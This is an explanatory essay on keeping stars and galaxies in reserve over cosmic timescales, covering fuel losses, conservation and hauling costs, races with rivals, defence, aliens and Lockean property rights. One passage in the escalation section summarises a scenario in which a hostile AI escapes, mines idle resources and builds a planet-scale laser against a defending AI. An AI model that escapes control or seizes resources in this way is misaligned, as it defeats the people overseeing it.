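If dark energy changes over time, the universe could expand forever at a slowing rate or eventually collapse. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) fits a model in which the acceleration ends in 27 to 92 billion years. Space then keeps expanding ever more slowly, and no galaxy is permanently out of reach. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits a different model and finds a 93.8% probability that its parameters lead to an eventual collapse. That figure assumes the model is right and depends on the chosen data and starting assumptions, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse. Neither future would noticeably change what is lost by waiting a million years. Both matter for a wait of a trillion years, because a collapse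 might destroy the reserve first, and an end to acceleration would remove the need to collect distant matter quickly.

### What a star loses by shining

Sandberg and colleagues calculate the loss from starlight by multiplying the Sun's power by its lifetime of ten billion years:

3.8 × 10²⁶ W × 3.16 × 10¹⁷ s ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ J.

This energy is equivalent to 1.35 × 10²⁷ kg of mass, or 0.068% of the Sun's mass. They conclude that starlight is a minor waste, provided that someone can later convert the remaining mass into energy.

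With less powerful technology, the same starlight is a much larger share of what the star could have supplied. If a Sun-like star were pure hydrogen, which releases about 0.7% of its mass in fusion, it would lose 0.068% / 0.7%, or about a tenth, of its potential fusion energy over its lifetime. Since such a star starts out only about 72% hydrogen, the share is about 13%. Ord mentions the intermediate option of dropping matter into a black hole, which releases 5.7% of the matter's mass as it heats up and radiates on the way in. Burnt-out helium should work as well as hydrogen for this.

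| What the beneficiaries can do | Share of the star's mass they can turn into energy | Share of that energy gone when a Sun-like star burns out |
|---|---|---|
| Convert any matter completely | 100% | 0.07% |
| Drop matter into black holes | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Fuse hydrogen | About 0.5% | About 13% |
| Only collect starlight | 0.07% | 100% |

Nobody has built an engine for either of the top two rows. A holder who counts on having one can ignore the energy lost as starlight, but if that assumption is wrong, they will hand over much less usable energy than promised.

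Small stars burn a larger share of their hydrogen than large ones, but much more slowly. Hooper's approximate formulas in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) give a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass about 0.0012 times the Sun's brightness for 3.2 trillion years. Such a star would emit 37% of the Sun's lifetime energy from 10% of its mass, or 3.7 times as much per kilogram, and burn about half its hydrogen. Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, says stars of this size can shine for up to ten trillion years. To last that long, they would have to be dimmer on average than Hooper's formula implies, because at that brightness their hydrogen would run out after six or seven trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues assume that lifetime energy is proportional to mass, which understates the loss from the smallest and most common stars.

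This also affects their explanation for the missing aliens. They point out that if starlight wasted much of the reserve, sleeping civilisations would put out their stars or enclose them to catch the light, and astronomers would have seen this on a large scale. So sleeping civilisations can stay hidden only if they expect to get far more energy from mass than fusion does, which would make the loss to starlight minor.

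### What a galaxy loses

A galaxy also loses ordinary matter to black holes. According to Sandberg and colleagues, about 2.5% of the mass that goes into new stars ends up in black holes. A galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year would lose 25,000 solar masses this way in a million years, less than a millionth of the mass of the stars in a galaxy like ours. How much of this counts as a loss again depends on technology. Nobody can build a computer or a planet out of a black hole, but it might be useful to people who get their energy by dropping matter into one.

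Star formation and activity around central black holes drive galactic winds, which carry gas out of a galaxy. A burst of star formation can remove 100,000 to a million solar masses of gas from a dwarf galaxy, and 100 million to ten billion from the large galaxies that form stars most violently. The gravity of dark matter helps most large galaxies keep their gas. The fraction that escapes may be below 4%, and gas falling in from outside may more than replace it. A holder choosing between reserves would therefore do well to prefer large, quiet galaxies to dwarfs.

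Collisions between galaxies also throw out gas and stars. The Milky Way will have merged with Andromeda by the time the Local Group is isolated, and Ord expects the surrounding dwarf galaxies to join them within about 450 billion years. Over far longer periods, stars that pass close to each other exchange energy until most have escaped the galaxy and the rest have fallen into its central black hole. Sandberg and colleagues give 10¹⁹ years for this process in one passage and 10¹⁶ in another. Even the shorter figure is thousands of times longer than the longest wait anyone has proposed for a reserve.

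The next table compares the losses that are easiest to calculate. The figures for stars follow from the lifetimes and energies above if stars burn at a steady rate.

| Length of wait | Reachable galaxies lost if nobody leaves | Fusion energy lost by a Sun-like star | Fusion energy lost by a star of a tenth the mass | Mass lost by a Sun-like star as light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 650 million | 1 in 1.5 billion |
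| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 15 million |
| 1 billion years | About 20% | 1.4% | 0.016% | 0.007% |
| 1 trillion years | All outside the Local Group | 13%, and the star is dead | 16% | 0.07% |

For waits of up to a million years, even with the worst technology in the table, d never exceeds 0.02%, well below the 1% assumed in the worked example of the value of holding. Over such periods, a reserve's success depends almost entirely on rivals and on the holder's honesty. After a billion years, holders who stayed at home have lost a lot to cosmic expansion, but the burning of fuel by stars has barely begun to matter. It becomes a concern only for waits of tens of billions of years or more.

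### Slowing the losses

Preventing black holes might take fewer resources than any other form of conservation. The holder would have to stop stars of more than about 25 solar masses from forming, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest using dust to do this. Dust cools a collapsing gas cloud, so the cloud breaks up into several small stars instead of one large one. The dust needs to be only about a hundred-thousandth of the gas by mass. In a galaxy that forms one solar mass of stars a year, that is roughly three Earth masses of dust annually, and the galaxy's stars produce about 250 times that much heavy material. Breaking up a cloud with bursts of radiation instead might take on the order of a thousand years of the Sun's output, or one ten-millionth of what the Sun emits in its lifetime.

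Extracting gas from stars saves more fuel. Lifting a kilogram out of the Sun takes 2 × 10¹¹ joules, only about 0.03% of what a kilogram of hydrogen releases in fusion. At that rate, taking the whole Sun apart would need about 4 × 10⁴¹ joules, which is as much as it radiates in some 30 million years. By this rough calculation, a holder could save most of the 13% that a young Sun-like star would otherwise burn, using only 0.3% of the star's lifetime output. Energy doesn't seem to be the obstacle, though the figures ignore inefficiency and nobody knows how to do it.

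Other projects would waste more than they saved. One idea in the aestivation paper is to stop galactic winds by enclosing a galaxy in a balloon of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns and save only about ten times its weight in gas, but getting enough carbon would mean mining stars or gas clouds with a total mass of 400 million Suns.

Avoiding a galactic collision would be worse still. The holder would have to change a galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres per second, for example by slinging stars past the central black hole and out of the galaxy at 1,000 kilometres per second. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that this would use up 10% of the galaxy's mass, while the rocket equation gives about 20% if one galaxy does all the moving. But more than 95% of a galaxy's mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to expel. If only ordinary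 matter can serve as propellant, the holder would have to expel practically all of it, which is more than the collision would lose.

### Hauling matter together

Conservation can also mean bringing matter together before cosmic expansion separates it. Hooper imagines a civilisation that encloses distant stars in collectors and turns their light into thrust to move them towards its home. If all the energy in a Sun-like star's light went into moving the star for a billion years, it would reach 1.2% of light speed. Reflecting the light in one direction would give less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would also have to expel some of the star's mass, or another star's, as propellant.

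Stars between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass suit this plan best. Heavier stars would burn out on the way, and lighter ones are too dim to outrun the expansion. If the stars travel at no more than 10% of light speed, the method could collect them from as far as about 160 million light years away. Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would without the plan.

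That gain hides a large expense. A Sun-like star that spent its entire life accelerating would top out at

√(2 × 0.00068) ≈ 3.7% of light speed,

and would have no hydrogen left to burn in its core when it got there. A star that accelerated for only a billion years would arrive with more fuel, but from 50 million light years away the trip would take over four billion years. Hooper assumes that all the collected energy goes into motion, and leaves it to the civilisation to work out how.

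Loeb objects that no known technology can move stars, and that Sun-like stars are a poor store for the distant future because they last only about ten billion years. It would be easier for people to move to where gravity has already gathered matter. The Virgo cluster, whose centre is about 50 million light years away, contains the equivalent of a thousand Milky Ways, and the Coma cluster, six times as far away, is another massive reservoir. Since two large galaxies dominate the Local Group, settling in Virgo would give a civilisation perhaps 500 times as much matter. Hauling stars might eventually yield several times more, but it seems a poor choice if much of their matter is used up on the way.

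Sandberg and colleagues consider hauling on a much larger scale, using mass itself as fuel. Suppose the expansion carries a shipment away at a fraction β of light speed, and a perfect engine converts part of the shipment into light to drive the rest home. The share that arrives is at most

√((1 − β) / (1 + β)).

A shipment keeps 90% of its mass if it comes from where β is 0.1, 58% where β is 0.5, and a third where β is 0.8. Across the whole region from which matter could return, an estimated 35% of the mass would arrive. That figure falls to 7.7% after allowing for the time it takes to travel out to the matter, which recedes faster in the meantime.

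Most of the missing 92% would be out of reach rather than spent as fuel. On these assumptions, anything now more than about 8.2 billion light years away would be too far to bring back by the time the haulers reached it, which excludes about four-fifths of the mass. Roughly 42% of the matter within range would arrive, which is still about 2,700 times the mass of a supercluster. If dark matter and thin gas can't power the engines, however, the yield drops about a hundredfold, to around 27 superclusters, and lifting matter out of the clusters where it now sits would reduce it further. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to stop on arrival.

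Beneficiaries who don't need their matter in one place have little reason to haul it. A guard at each distant cluster would keep the cluster available to whoever was there, without burning half of it on transport. Hauling makes sense for a single project that has to stay connected for more than about 100 billion years, and choosing such a project largely decides what the reserve is for.

### The holder's dilemma

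A reserve shrinks if its holder does nothing, and conserving it means changing it. Conservation sometimes takes little energy, as with dust, and sometimes takes more than it saves, as with the balloon. Even a project that takes little energy can rule out some purposes. A galaxy without massive stars would have no bright blue stars and fewer of the explosions that scatter heavy elements, so people who wanted the sky left alone, or wanted new rocky planets to keep forming, would lose part of what they hoped for. Dismantling a star destroys whatever depended on its light, and moving a galaxy leaves none of it as wilderness.

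Doing nothing isn't neutral either. It favours those who want nature to run its course over those who want as much computation or as many lives as possible. Over a billion years, an untouched Sun-like star burns fuel that no one can recover later.

If the reflection lasts no more than about a million years, though, the holder can put off this choice and lose almost nothing. A Sun-like star left alone for that long loses one part in 74,000 of its fusion energy, and dismantling it would take 30 million years anyway. Starting early is a mistake if there is even a small chance that the beneficiaries will want the star intact. The beneficiaries should decide about conservation along with everything else, and the holder should leave the stars as they are until then. The uncertainty about dark energy is another reason to wait before moving anything, since distant matter might turn out to remain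 within reach.

A holder who plans to wait trillions of years can't put off deciding how to use the reserve for that long. By then every Sun-like star shining today will be dead. People who want natural daylight could still live around small stars, and Loeb notes that two nearby examples, Proxima Centauri and TRAPPIST-1, have planets about the size of Earth. People who want the most energy would need to start extracting hydrogen long before then, unless they can get energy from black holes or by converting mass completely.

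Treating parts of a reserve differently would satisfy more of these wishes. Bennett and colleagues hope that a civilisation which stored most of its matter would keep a few stars and supernovae as public art, since this would take little from the whole. A holder could likewise dismantle some galaxies and leave others untouched. The beneficiaries would have to choose the proportions, and they would have billions of years to do so before the stars lost much of their fuel.

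## Keeping rivals out, and how much that takes

A reserve loses almost nothing to natural processes in a million years, but a rival could take all of it within decades. The value of holding it therefore depends heavily on s, the chance that no rival takes it, and on the resources the holder must use to keep s high. A lone guard running on 10¹⁰ watts uses a negligible share of a star's output, but whether such a small guard is enough depends on who else wants the star.

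### What it costs to get there first

A holder who arrives first only has to keep newcomers out, which should be easier than evicting them. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for arriving first starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that turn the planet into more panels, which orbit the Sun and power faster digging. Even if each batch takes five years to build and place, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the digging in the last four. The finished swarm would turn a third of the Sun's light into useful power.

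Most of a probe's launch mass is the rocket that stops it at its destination. Stopping a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed takes about 14 tons of fusion rocket, and from 99% it would take more than a billion tons. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each engine to a speed from which it could feasibly stop the probe. The last two columns show how long the launches would need the whole swarm's power.

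| Braking engine | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Time, 30-gram payload | Time, 500-ton payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| None (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 750 years |

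The counts are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because they include only bright galaxies. Even the entry that needs the most energy, 11,400 years of the Sun's output, uses only about a millionth of its lifetime total. Each probe that arrives would build its own launcher and send more probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach nearly every star.

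Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rocket efficiencies and the amount of intergalactic dust their weakest assumptions. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the amount of dust. For the farthest galaxies it is about e³·⁴, or 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust it would be e³⁴, or hundreds of trillions, and they concede that going beyond the Local Group would then be problematic.

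Low costs help rivals too, so what counts is being faster than they are. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considered two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If a group turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, its probes reach a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²).

The richer group can match its rival's probes one for one and still have energy left over to send its own faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but a richer group that noticed would do the same and still win. If each side can see what the other is doing, the richer one gets everything, so the poorer group's best hope is to leave early and in secret.

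Leaving early otherwise matters less than it sounds, because over a billion light years, an extra billionth of light speed makes up for a year's delay. Stopping to gather fuel can even get a group there sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years, or 214 if it first spent about a decade harvesting nearby stars. A holder who leaves the nearest stars untouched could therefore lose the distant ones to a rival who harvests those nearby.

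### Races that waste the prize

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled such a race over many generations, with nobody enforcing rights to unclaimed stars. A colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, then launches seeds towards others, and whoever lands first keeps the place. Eventually everyone at the frontier descends from the colonists who moved fastest, whatever the first colonists wanted. Hanson showed that at the very front, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found a new colony. If more survived, some colonists could give up part of that growth for extra speed and pull ahead, so competition continues until the whole surplus is spent on speed.

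The first colonists racing outward would not use up everything they passed. Hanson compares their frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. They would have no time for projects that are slow to yield resources, such as taking a star apart. A reserve of ordinary stars might survive this first wave, but Hanson notes that slower waves of colonists could follow and use what the first had left.

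Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this selection needs many short hops. If two or three generations can reach every star, the fastest lineages have little time to take over. In a later paper, Sandberg finds only two situations in which devoting enormous resources to probes makes sense. One is a route so dangerous that almost every probe is lost. The other is a race in which both sides have reached the highest speed their probes can survive, and each sends extra probes to improve its chance of winning.

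The lottery could be very wasteful. As an original illustration, suppose two rivals compete for a galaxy worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends x against y can expect

xV / (x + y) − x.

If two rivals race for a galaxy worth V, neither can do better once both spend V/4, so together they use up half its value. Ten rivals would use up 90%. At the start nobody would have enough resources to do this, because one solar system is tiny compared to a galaxy, but racers who already owned many stars would. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg adds that they need good ground rules before distance cuts them off from each other. A holder who only declines to race does not help establish those rules.

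### Whether defenders have the advantage

Defence is dominant when taking a place takes far more resources than holding it, and the larger this advantage, the smaller the guard can be. Suppose attackers need k times the defender's power to win. For a guard of 10¹⁰ watts to hold off a rival who can bring the Sun's entire output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, k would have to be about 40 million billion. If k were 1,000, the guard would need a thousandth of a star's light and collectors weighing about 8% of our asteroid belt, which would still leave nearly all of the reserve intact. If k were 1, the guard would need all of the star's light, so its collectors would have to enclose the star.

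The AI researcher Beren Millidge has made a detailed case for a large k, which Rob Wiblin presented for 80,000 Hours. If a civilisation controlling all of Andromeda attacked one controlling the Milky Way, 2.5 million light years away, it could combine the light of its stars into a laser of 10³⁵ watts. That is enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attackers would see each target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be by then, but not where a habitat would be if it kept changing its orbit at random.

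Projectiles can steer towards a moving target as they approach, but a defender who sees one launched at 90% of light speed has about 250,000 years to prepare and only has to nudge it off course. An invasion fleet has to brake, which makes it visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy whose industry is all nearby. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, provided the defenders are technologically mature, spread out and prepared.

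A minimal claim meets few of those conditions. Part of the recommended defence is to extract the hydrogen from the stars and divide it among billions of moving habitats, which would use the reserve to save it. If the stars are left intact, they can't dodge an attack. But a rival who wants the resources has no reason to destroy them, so only the guard needs to hide. In Sandberg's race model, claims hold because claimants can threaten to destroy the resources rather than lose them, and a guard that can't destroy its reserve can't make that threat.

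To take a star, a rival eventually has to land something there, and newcomers start small. One square kilometre of panels near Mercury's orbit would supply about 3 × 10⁹ watts, less than a third of the guard's power. If the guard did nothing, the newcomer could have the star's whole output 31 years later. The guard ought to notice the arrival in time, because a 15-ton probe braking from 80% of light speed has to shed as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half. Missing the first landing would be risky. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites a 2019 study which found that probes designed to hunt other self-replicating probes hardly reduce their numbers.

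A guard could also stay small and build more defences only when it saw an attack coming, but it would have enough time only if the attackers started far away. If the guard needs 31 years to mobilise and the attackers travel at 99% of light speed, they must launch from more than 3,000 light years away for the guard to see them in time. If they launched from a star ten light years away, the guard would see the launch only 37 days before they arrived.

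### The escalation argument

The short essay *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that such restraint is unsafe. In its scenario, a friendly AI defends the Earth but stays there because the people in charge don't want to colonise space. A hostile AI escapes, mines the resources the defender left alone, and builds a laser with a beam wider than the Earth. The essay concludes that if resources can bring decisive military superiority, a defender must mobilise enough of them to beat any weapon others could build from the rest.

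Applied to a reserve, in an original formulation, the argument runs:

1. A guard must be able to defeat whatever a rival could bring.
2. Rivals can grow by using resources that the holder leaves idle.
3. The holder must therefore build as much industry as they could, or stop them from building theirs.
4. Building uses up the reserve, and stopping rivals means ruling them, so a contested claim can't stay minimal.

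The first step is true, but the guard doesn't need to be as strong as the rival. If k is 1,000, the holder can let a rival grow to a thousand times the guard's size. The second step is weaker for racing than for fighting, because more energy makes a bigger laser but won't get a probe there sooner once dust limits its speed. A commenter on the essay objected that thin structures in space are fragile, so a projectile that takes few resources could wreck the laser before it fired. The reply was that the hostile AI could build farther away.

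The third step leaves out the possibility that two holders who both prefer small guards could agree to keep them small and inspect each other's industry. This seems feasible inside one solar system, because a large swarm of collectors is hard to hide from nearby inspectors. It fails over long distances, because cheating takes too long to detect. Forethought gives the example of Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, who agree that each will spend resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep the bargain for two million years before finding out. A treaty limiting guards would have the same problem, and a cheater would need only decades to build a swarm.

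Inspection works best between neighbours and is useless between galaxies, while defence gets stronger with distance. The hardest case may be stars tens to thousands of light years apart, where news arrives too late for enforcing a treaty and an attack at nearly light speed still gives little warning.

The other reply is to arrive early. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation with no use for the universe might still fill it with "police probes" that would unobtrusively prevent unauthorised changes. Each civilisation might be happy to leave the universe alone but fear that another would not, and each would know that others saw its precautions as aggression. They argue that the safest course is to occupy everything first, because doing so takes so few resources.

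This keeps each guard small but posts guards everywhere, so the claim uses little in any one place while covering an enormous area. It addresses the worry about using up the reserve but not the worry about ruling others, since everyone who arrived later would live under the first arrival's police. The escalation argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about power than about consumption.

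### States and companies on Earth

The most immediate rivals are on Earth, and they may settle the contest before any probe leaves the solar system. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), a podcast episode from November, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Being first would also bring advantages such as scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failure, and material that doesn't have to be lifted from Earth. The episode considers whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space, and how they might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

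Millidge's reasons for expecting defence to win don't apply here, because the distances are at most light-hours and nobody is prepared. Small leads also grow quickly. Capacity has to double about every seven months on average to grow from one square kilometre of panels to a full swarm in 31 years. At that rate, a country one year ahead has 3.4 times as much power as its rival, and a country two years ahead has nearly 12 times as much. According to Sandberg's analysis, the richer side could then beat the poorer one to every star.

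Nuclear deterrence may not restrain the leader. Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, doubts that a superpower could convincingly threaten mutual destruction over a rival's refusal to share the galaxy. Its leaders would risk their own ruin over stars that none of them would live to see. On the podcast, Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to undermine deterrence but not to use it.

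A distant reserve can't protect anyone from losing this race, since the losing side's guards would arrive second. It could make the race less attractive if everyone credibly agreed to hold the stars in common, because the winner would gain less. Forethought's proposed limits on capturing sunlight matter for the same reason. According to the podcast, launch dominance could also shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. Including the stars in that bargain would be easier before either side is far ahead, because a country with 99% of launch capacity has little reason to share.

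### Settlers who break ranks

Even if a single authority controls the solar system, some of its people may leave without permission. Armstrong and Sandberg mention space enthusiasts, religious groups, criminals, persecuted minorities, and utilitarians who want to fill the universe with value. They would need only a few probes, and pursuers with the same top speed could not catch these before they arrived.

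The runaways could get permanently out of reach only at the edge of the reachable universe, which shrinks by about three galaxies a year, so a year's head start would win them roughly three galaxies that no pursuer could reach. Pursuers could follow them anywhere else, but would arrive as attackers, so the runaways would have any advantage that comes from defending. The holder can have that advantage instead by posting a guard in advance. For stars close to home, inspecting launches would probably take fewer resources than posting guards.

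One reckless settlement might also endanger all the others. Jordan Stone argues that interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future, because a spacefaring civilisation could cause disasters that spread or have unlimited range. The best-known candidate is vacuum decay, in which a violent enough event tips empty space into a more stable state, and a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Forethought calls this worry the "vulnerable universe hypothesis" and stresses that the science is uncertain. If such a disaster is possible, even strong borders would not protect a settlement from it.

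The danger comes from the number of settlements. Suppose each one has an independent chance of one in a billion of ever causing such a disaster. With ten billion settlements, the expected number of disasters is ten, and the chance of avoiding them all is e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. If 99% of those places stay empty, the chance rises to 90%. This is a good argument for a large reserve, although it assumes that guards are much less likely than settlers to cause a disaster. Keeping everyone in one place is also risky, since Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilisation with only a few stars could die in a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst.

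The philosopher Émile Torres reached a similarly bleak conclusion in Nautilus, arguing from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that colonising the universe could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture largely flawed and expresses concern that such arguments will delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. Defence dominance would support the reply on wars of conquest, but it doesn't answer Stone, because a bubble moving at light speed would reach a guard without warning.

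### Aliens

Nobody can make an agreement with a civilisation they have never detected. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when humanity might meet "grabby" aliens. The paper defines these as civilisations that expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until other grabby civilisations displace them.

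Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early. If evolution must pass n very unlikely steps to produce advanced life, its chance of succeeding within a time T grows as Tⁿ. Their middle estimate for n is 6, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. They explain humanity's early date by a deadline. They argue that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation that finds the sky empty must have arisen before then.

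"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates the number of hard steps needed to produce a grabby civilisation from Earth's history, the rate at which such civilisations appear from humanity's date, and their speed of expansion from our not seeing any. Slow expanders would appear as large shapes in the sky, whereas the light from fast ones would arrive only shortly before they do. On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

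*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and its own model omits them. In that model, probes moving at a tenth of light speed would have overrun half the universe by now if more than about one galaxy in a million had launched them. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. An empty-looking sky may mean that such launches are extremely rare, but Ivliev points out that it doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly.

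If Hanson and colleagues are right, each grabby civilisation will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants would then typically hold at most about one in 700 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, and others would own most of the rest before a guard arrived. Sandberg recommends concentrating on the distance at which one expects to meet neighbours, since there is little matter closer in and others will probably have taken what lies beyond.

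Waiting to expand loses more territory if aliens are expanding too, but not much more. Suppose two frontiers moving at almost light speed would meet a billion light years from Earth. If humanity leaves a million years late, they meet half a million light years closer. Ignoring the expansion of space, that shortens humanity's reach by 0.05% and reduces its volume by about three times as much, or 0.15%. If the frontiers would have met at 200 million light years, the reduction is 0.75%. Cosmic expansion alone causes a loss of 0.02% over the same period, so humanity could still spend a million years reflecting at an acceptable loss.

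Guarding the border would be harder. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, each civilisation stops expanding where it meets another, which assumes that neither can push the other back. A tiny guard beside an untouched star might not stop a rival. The holder could build strong defences near the border and post minimal guards everywhere else. A shell with a thickness of 1% of the radius contains only 3% of the volume, but fortifying it would still use part of the reserve before anyone had decided what the reserve was for.

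Keeping aliens out may not be worth even a small effort. Wiblin points out that humanity holding a galaxy is good only if our descendants would do better with it than whoever would otherwise have taken it. People who hold a galaxy in reserve because they don't yet know what to use it for have little basis for claiming that their descendants would do better.

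## Whether ownership needs use: Locke, Rousseau and Kant

A guard may be able to keep everyone out of a galaxy that its owner has no right to, but rights still affect security, because the guard doesn't have to fight rivals who accept the owner's claim. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European philosophers argued about how land that belongs to nobody, or to everybody, can become one person's property. John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that the first owner had to work the land, but Immanuel Kant disagreed. They were writing about land, so the applications to space below are inferences. The test case is a lifeless planetary system where a holder has posted one small guard and touched nothing else.

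### Locke: ownership by labour

Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), assumed that God gave the earth to everyone in common. He argued that individuals could still come to own parts of it without everyone's consent, because people would have starved if they had needed it. In his view, people own their bodies and therefore their labour. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes labour with it and may then keep others from it, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Someone who gathers acorns or fills a pitcher with water therefore owns them. Locke also counted turf cut by his servant as his own, so work by an AI might earn ownership for the people it serves.

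Some of Locke's examples suggest that guarding could count as labour. He thinks hunters have a claim to a hare while they are still chasing it, because of the effort of finding and pursuing it, and sending a machine to another star takes more effort. But his rule for land is stricter. People own only the land that they till, plant and improve, and whose product they can use. Enclosing land isn't enough, because if the grass inside the fence rots, the land still counts as waste and anyone else may take it.

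A guard resembles a fence. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, remarked that someone who builds a fence around a territory would presumably own only the fence and the ground directly under it. By that reasoning, the holder would own only the guard and perhaps the asteroid that supplied its materials. Nozick also asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He considered limiting the claim to the smallest area in which the work lowers entropy. A guard that repairs itself maintains order in its own parts but not in the star.

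Nozick doubted that mixing creates ownership. He asked whether, if he poured a can of tomato juice into the sea, he would own the sea or have wasted his juice. A guard would be an even smaller addition to a star. Half a kilogram of juice is about 4 × 10⁻²² of the mass of the oceans, while a thousand-ton guard is 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of the mass of the Sun, a fraction about 700 times smaller.

Perhaps labour earns ownership because it makes things more valuable. Locke estimated that farmed land yields at least ten times as much as wild land, so someone who lives off ten enclosed acres in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. Guarding a star produces nothing, but it does make the holder's plan more valuable. In the earlier example, 1% of the reserve is lost to nature and the chance of faithful release is 80%. Raising the chance of no theft from 50% to 80% then raises the value of holding from 40 to 63.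 But this gain comes from keeping the star from a rival, and if the rival would have used it well, mankind may gain nothing. Nozick also asked why the labourer should get the whole object and not just the added value, which here is 23 out of 63.

Two modern readings of Locke differ on whether guarding a star could make it the holder's property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* describes James Tully's view that people own what they make, much as God owns what he created. The holder did not make the star, so on this reading the holder owns only the guard. John Simmons instead understands labour as purposeful activity aimed at meeting the needs and conveniences of life. Guarding a star for later people might qualify, although the holder can't yet say which needs it will meet.

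### Whether starlight spoils

Locke also limited what people can acquire through labour to as much as they can use before it spoils. Those who let fruit rot or venison go bad have taken their neighbours' share. Sandefur (2010), in *Don't let the environmentalists "save" the moon, too!*, applied this objection to idle land on the Moon. But Locke allowed people to keep as much metal and as many diamonds as they pleased, because he objected to "the perishing of any thing uselesly" in a holding, not to its size. Lunar rock doesn't rot either, so the spoilage rule wouldn't limit how much rock anyone could hold.

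A shining star is harder to judge, because it burns hydrogen that nobody can restore, and its light goes to waste. In the holder's defence, the star would have shone into empty space anyway, just as fruit rots on trees that nobody owns. But Locke blamed people for what perished in their possession, so the holder becomes answerable for losses that were previously nobody's fault. A sensible test is whether anyone else would have used the light. The holder has taken nobody's share if no rival could have reached the star, but if the guard turned away settlers who had collectors ready, the light lost since then is spoilage by the holder.

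A short wait wastes little fuel, since a Sun-like star burns only a tiny share of its supply in a million years. The smallest stars burn so little that they are almost as durable as Locke's diamonds. The holder could avoid even this waste by letting others collect the light without disturbing the star, but that would give possible rivals a source of power inside the reserve.

Removing gas from the star to save its fuel would better meet Locke's conditions for ownership, because it is plainly labour and it reduces the waste. Under his theory, therefore, a holder who rearranges the star has the strongest claim, and one who leaves it untouched so that beneficiaries can still choose to keep it that way has the weakest.

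Locke thought that money had loosened the spoilage limit, because owners can sell their surplus for gold, which does not spoil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist C. B. Macpherson concluded that the limit no longer matters once people use money. His conclusion holds only where people can trade. Locke observed that nobody would enclose even 100,000 acres of excellent farmland in the middle of America with no hope of selling what it produced. The owner of a galaxy too far away to send anything back would also be unable to sell what it produced.

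### Enough for everyone else

There are at least 10²¹ stars within reach, or more than 100 billion for each person alive, so leaving enough for others seems easy unless one holder claims them all. Nozick considered an argument that an eventual shortage would invalidate every earlier claim too. Whoever takes the last star leaves none for the next person, so that claim is wrong. Whoever took the star before it therefore left nothing that anyone else could rightfully take, so that claim was wrong too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

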